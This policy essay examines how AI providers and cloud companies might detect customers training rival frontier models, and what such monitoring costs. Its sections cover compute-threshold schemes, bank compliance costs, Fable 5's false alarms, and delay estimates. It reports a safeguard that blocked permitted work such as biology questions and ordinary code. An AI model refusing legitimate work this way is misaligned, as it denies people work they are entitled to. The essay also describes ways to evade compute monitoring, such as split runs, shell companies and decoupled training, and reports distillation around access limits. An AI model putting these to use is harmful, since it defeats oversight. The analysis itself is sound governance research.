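The method has two stages. The first compares each job with thresholds for total computation, computation per second and the speed of the connections between machines. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds all three thresholds, and as potential training if it exceeds only one or two. The threshold for total computation has to be well below the legal limit, so that it also catches the pieces of a training run that has been split up. For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the suggested threshold is 10²⁴.

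The second stage adds up a customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that run one after another, since each could continue training the same model. It also combines simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data, because the parts of a distributed training run must regularly share updates to the model. If the combined total or speed is too high, this stage refers the customer to an inspector.

A developer might try to disguise training as a weather simulation by adding fake activity. Seferis and Fist point out that fake activity can only increase the measurements, so the job would still exceed the thresholds. They conclude that the method works against all the forms of splitting they considered, unless developers learn to train parts of a model almost independently. The parts would then exchange too little data to reveal that they are connected. Experiments have already cut this traffic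 about 500-fold, but with only four servers of eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters.

The traffic could remain noticeable at a larger scale. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the sites training it shared updates every 500 steps over a run of 100,000 steps, each site would send 2 terabytes 200 times, or 400 terabytes in total. Over 100 days, that is 4 terabytes a day, which is normal for a video company but unusual for a training job that normally sends almost nothing off-site.

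These results come from reasoning about the method, and the study reports no detection rate or false positive rate from real jobs. The false positive rate could be high. Seferis and Fist want the speed threshold low enough that a frontier run below it would take at least three years. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that threshold is about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the theoretical peak of roughly 1,100 H100 chips. Many companies that train no models use that many chips to run finished models for customers. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because they expect few companies to be involved, but this becomes less likely as large clusters become more common.

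The third assumption causes a more basic problem, because the second stage adds up only the jobs that belong to one customer. A rival that rents each piece through a different shell company would look like several smaller customers. Cloud companies would then need the same ownership checks as AI providers, and shell companies would defeat those checks in the same way. Cloud companies do have one advantage over AI providers, because a partly trained model has to move from one piece of the run to the next, and a transfer of several terabytes between supposedly unrelated customers is a good reason to investigate.

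The scheme could give an AI provider the names of companies doing very large training runs, which the provider could compare with its customer list. Even a perfect scheme, though, would not show who had used Claude to write the training code. Most frontier developers are already well known, so the names would mainly help with secretive ones. The names might also arrive late, since much of a developer's research needs only a few chips and would happen before the large run.

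Neither proposal covers a rival that trains in its own data centre. Egan and Heim suggest that a scheme could eventually cover companies' internal computing, but leave this to further research. Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI research already takes place at the companies that own the largest data centres, or in partnership with them. xAI has enough chips that SpaceX now rents some of them to Anthropic and Google, The Decoder reported. Under a cloud KYC scheme, SpaceX would check its customers, including Anthropic, but no outside cloud company would monitor what xAI trained on its remaining chips.

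## Counting the costs and the gains

Screening requests, reviewing accounts and checking who owns a customer all cost a provider money. These checks also harm honest customers through false alarms and lost privacy. AI companies have published little about these costs and harms, so banks' spending on anti-money-laundering compliance is the best place to start.

### What monitoring costs a bank

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that 11 American banks each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on AML compliance in 2018. The estimates cover staff time, software and outside firms. GAO chose the banks to differ in size and type, so they don't represent all American banks.

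Compliance took up about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and 0.6% at the three largest. GAO noted that other studies also found compliance to be proportionately more burdensome for small institutions. The same is probably true of AI companies, because a classifier needs training examples, tests and updates however many customers it screens. If this work cost $5 million a year, a provider with revenue of $50 million would spend 10% of its revenue on it. Anthropic would spend less than 0.01%, since its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*).

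Banks spend most of their reporting budget on alerts, and most alerts don't lead to a report. On average, monitoring and investigation made up about 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reports, and writing and filing them only about 7%. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in a year, opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports. It spent about $4,100 per report, or about $5 per alert, so staff must have cleared most alerts within minutes.

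Some cases take much longer. The bank with the lowest cost per report, about $300, mostly reported structuring and spent less than two hours on each incident. The bank with the highest, about $18,000, filed only two reports, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and spent about 80 hours on each. Cases where customers use a model to help develop AI are probably more like the fraud cases, because a reviewer has to work out what the customer is trying to do.

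### A budget for reviewing alerts

Suppose a provider gets 10,000 alerts a month and each takes 30 minutes to review. That is 5,000 hours a month, which would take about 31 full-time reviewers working 160 hours each. If each reviewer costs $150,000 a year, the team costs about $4.7 million a year, or $39 per alert. If one alert in six is correct, the provider pays about $230 for each violation it finds. If one in 50 is correct, it pays about $2,000.

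The number of reviewers a provider needs depends heavily on how quickly they can dismiss the easy cases. If the provider investigated the same share of alerts as the community bank, it would open about 86 investigations a month. If each first look took five minutes and each investigation took ten hours, 11 reviewers would be enough. If every alert took two hours, the provider would need 125.

Reviewers who understand frontier training would also cost much more than $150,000 a year each. But even 125 of them at $600,000 each would cost $75 million a year, about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic could afford that, though it might not want to take so many engineers away from building models.

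Computing could cost more than staff, because the first classifier has to screen all traffic. If a provider spends $10 billion a year running its models, each 1% of extra computation costs $100 million. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, so the company had a strong reason to develop the two-stage design, which uses much less.

Lost revenue could be an even larger cost. At August's rate, the 5% to 7% of revenue that Anthropic attributed to rule-breaking customers would be more than $3 billion a year, though only some of that comes from rival developers.

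### Dropping whole groups of customers

A bank can also save money by refusing customers who are expensive to monitor. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Fact Sheet* (2023) calls this "de-risking" when the bank cuts off or restricts a broad category of customers instead of assessing each customer's risks.

At least six of the 11 banks in the cost study refused accounts to money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters. One small bank decided not to open a branch near a college campus because of the risks and cost of monitoring the many international students there.

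Larger surveys found that account closures are common. Of 86 banks with money transmitter customers that responded to a GAO survey, 40 had closed at least one of those customers' accounts for money-laundering reasons between 2014 and 2016. From another survey, GAO estimated that 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. These figures count banks, not customers, and some of the closures were probably justified.

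The Treasury found that profitability is the main factor in banks' decisions to de-risk. The law firm Davis Polk objects in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* that this plays down the government's role. Both could be right, because monitoring rules make some customers unprofitable. A community bank told GAO that money services businesses generally don't bring in enough revenue to cover the cost of monitoring them.

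An AI provider could face the same problem with small customers. If a researcher pays $100 a month and the provider keeps $40 after its other costs, one alert a month that costs $39 to handle would use up nearly all the profit. The provider could save money by keeping its strictest safeguards on for everyone in a group, such as university laboratories or start-ups that train models. These customers would lose less than they would if a bank closed their account, because they could still use an older model.

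One credit union kept its money services customers and charged them a monthly fee to cover part of the cost of monitoring them. An AI provider could likewise charge for trusted access, although students and small laboratories would find the fee hardest to pay.

No regulator fines an AI provider for failing to catch a rival developer, so providers have less reason than banks to drop whole groups of customers. But if a provider expected a foreign rival's use of its model to lead to export controls like those of June, excluding every customer who looked risky might seem the safest choice.

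### Complaints about false alarms

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. AI researchers complained within days. The research firm SemiAnalysis said the model was degrading its work on GPU inference (running finished models on graphics chips), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). Will Brown, research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect, felt Anthropic was telling the public that "we don't trust anybody else to do AI research".

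SemiAnalysis's work was not among the examples in Anthropic's system card, so this may have been a false alarm. But the safeguard was still hidden, so the firm couldn't be sure of the cause. The damage to Anthropic's reputation also continued after it made the safeguard visible. More than five months later, on November 27, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* still described the safeguard as undisclosed to users.

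The biology classifier caused more obvious mistakes. A small test posted under the name seconds0 used 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, but the test suggests that false alarms were concentrated in a few fields.

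Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some sessions stopped mid-task. This is more disruptive than a refused question when an agent has been working for hours, because someone has to notice and restart the work.

When Fable 5 returned in July, programmers complained about its new cybersecurity classifier. According to it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, even a request to find unused lines of code could trigger a fallback. Users working in C, C++ and Rust seemed particularly affected, as did files containing words such as "unsafe" or "hook". Both words are common in harmless code. In Rust, for example, "unsafe" is a keyword for code whose memory safety the compiler can't fully check.

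These reports came mainly from sites such as Reddit, where satisfied users have little reason to post, and they don't show how often the classifier was wrong. Anthropic did confirm that the classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Programmers write many AI kernels in languages based on C++, so an AI developer could trigger the cybersecurity classifier without doing anything the frontier-development classifier is meant to catch.

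### Keeping everyone's data for 30 days

Data retention affects everyone who uses the model, while false alarms affect only the customers whose requests the provider flags. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

The restriction was fairly narrow. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* explains that Microsoft removed Fable 5 from the versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that its own staff use. Other Claude models remained available because Anthropic stores no data from them under its arrangement with Microsoft. Microsoft also offered Fable 5 to its customers, so it was evidently concerned about its own data and not the model's quality.

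According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*, Microsoft worried that employees might accidentally share confidential information. Anthropic has promised to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to use it for training models or for anything unrelated to safety.

That promise matters most to customers who build AI themselves, because Anthropic may be their competitor. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, so a false alarm could leave a start-up's training code on a competitor's servers for that long, even if nobody there reads it.

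A 30-day retention period is short, though, for detecting a project that lasts six months. Keeping only a risk score and a short summary for longer would expose less of the customer's code, but it would give reviewers less evidence for correcting mistakes.

### How long does a refusal delay a rival?

A blocked rival can use the provider's fallback model, another company's model, an open-weight model or a model of its own. The length of the delay depends on how much more slowly the rival's project moves with the best of these, and on how long it takes for a substitute as good as the model it lost to appear.

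Let *a* be the speed of the rival's project with the blocked model, *b* its speed with the best substitute, and *g* the number of months until a substitute matches the blocked model. In those months the rival completes *gb* of work instead of *ga*. It then works at speed *a* and needs *g*(*a* − *b*)/*a* months to make up the difference. So for a project that lasts longer than *g* months,

delay = *g*(1 − *b*/*a*).

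The speeds and gaps below are invented, although the last two gaps are close to published estimates for open-weight models.

| Best substitute | Months until it matches (*g*) | Relative speed (*b*/*a*) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal model from another provider | 0 | 100% | None |
| Slightly weaker fallback model | 2 | 95% | 3 days |
| Open-weight model, small gap | 4 | 80% | 24 days |
| Open-weight model, large gap | 7 | 70% | 9 weeks |

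The provider can lengthen the delay by blocking the rival's access to each new model. But if substitutes stay *g* months behind, the total delay can't exceed *g* months, because the rival always has tools at least as good as those it would have had *g* months earlier without the block. This assumes that the rival doesn't also lose investors or staff because it has fallen behind.

The first row may best describe the current situation. OpenAI and Google sell frontier models and aren't known to screen requests for help with AI development. A rival willing to break Anthropic's terms would probably break theirs too. Some rivals, including OpenAI and Google, have their own frontier models. Anthropic's refusal therefore matters most to developers who have no strong model and can't get another company's.

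For those developers, the gap between closed and open-weight models matters most. The research organisation Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index is imprecise. Epoch's uncertainty range for the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which overlaps the range for GPT-5.5.

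The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. So a general index may be a poor guide to the gap in designing chips or debugging training runs. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. These models may be worse at frontier research, but a rival would also need help with many ordinary tasks.

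Published lags usually measure how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's best open one. A blocked rival needs to know when an open model will match today's best closed one, which may take longer. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, with a score of 51 on another general index, but Fable 5 had already reached 60 on that index.

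The relative speed, *b*/*a*, is harder to estimate. In August, AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, which suggests that models do a lot of the company's work. But agent hours don't measure research progress, since many experiments have to wait for chips. When xAI's engineers lost access to Claude in Cursor, Tony Wu expected a loss of productivity but didn't say how large. As models take over more of the research, the same gap will probably cause a longer delay. A four-month gap delays a project by six days if the substitute makes the work 5% slower, but by two months if the substitute halves its speed.

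Preventing distillation could also make refusals more effective. US agencies say that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If open-weight developers depend on closed models for some of their progress, cutting off that data would widen the gap between open and closed models. But enforcement doesn't seem to have made access expensive by June. The Next Web reported that resellers were then offering Claude to Chinese developers for as little as a tenth of its list price. It also quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable 5 to speed up their work. The agencies' later account of Moonshot suggests this was too optimistic.

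Honest researchers lose time in the same way. If the provider wrongly flags five permitted projects for each rival project, and all of them switch to the same substitute, honest teams lose about five days for each day a rival is delayed. A better substitute would shorten the delays for both groups but wouldn't change that ratio. A provider can justify the trade only if it values delaying a rival by a day more than five days of honest teams' research, or if it can reduce its false alarms.

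### Who should hold back?

Anthropic refuses to help customers build rival frontier AI partly to avoid speeding up less careful developers. That argument is strongest when the developer is close to the frontier and has no equally good substitute for Anthropic's models.

Jeremy Howard, who cofounded the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed almost the opposite policy. He argued in a post quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez that the laboratory with the best model should not use it for frontier research, but should let everyone else do so. Howard wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance.

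That conclusion doesn't quite follow. Other laboratories could use the best model to overtake its developer, and the frontier would still advance. Each new leader would also have to restrict itself. The former leader could still make progress with its older models and human researchers. But Howard's proposal exposes a weakness in Anthropic's position, because the company's own research with Claude probably advances the frontier more than a few rivals' debugging sessions do.

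Howard and Anthropic seem to worry about different dangers. If the main danger is how fast the best models improve, Anthropic could do more good by restricting itself. If the main danger is that careless developers will catch up, refusing to help them makes more sense, provided that Anthropic is more careful than they are. Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that it is, so outside evaluation of its safeguards would make this argument more convincing.

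Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, is more worried about concentrated power. He accepts that Anthropic is within its rights, but argues that AI is safer when people outside a few companies understand it and can build it. A safeguard that slows academics and open-model developers could weaken that protection, even if it also slows some careless laboratories.

Lambert also reported that Anthropic's actions had motivated people building open models. If that leads to better open-weight models, the safeguard could narrow the gap between open and restricted models that its effect depends on. But a careful company with a larger lead might be able to slow down later without losing its position. That is reassuring only if the company can be trusted to slow down, and a public listing would add shareholder pressure to keep going.

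Another, simpler defence is that a company doesn't have to help its competitors, and American competition law generally supports this. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised companies' freedom to choose their customers, except when they are trying to create or maintain a monopoly. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), it ruled against a dominant ski company that had stopped offering a joint ticket with a smaller competitor, even though the arrangement had been profitable. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it described the *Aspen* decision as at or near the outer limit of liability.

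A provider that cuts off a paying rival somewhat resembles the ski company, but the rival would have to show that the provider has monopoly power, which is harder when several companies sell frontier models. Because a refused developer can turn to those other companies, Anthropic's refusal is easier to defend in court but also less effective. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to refuse the same developers, they would remove the closest substitutes and delay those developers longer, but a joint boycott carries much greater legal risk than one company's refusal.
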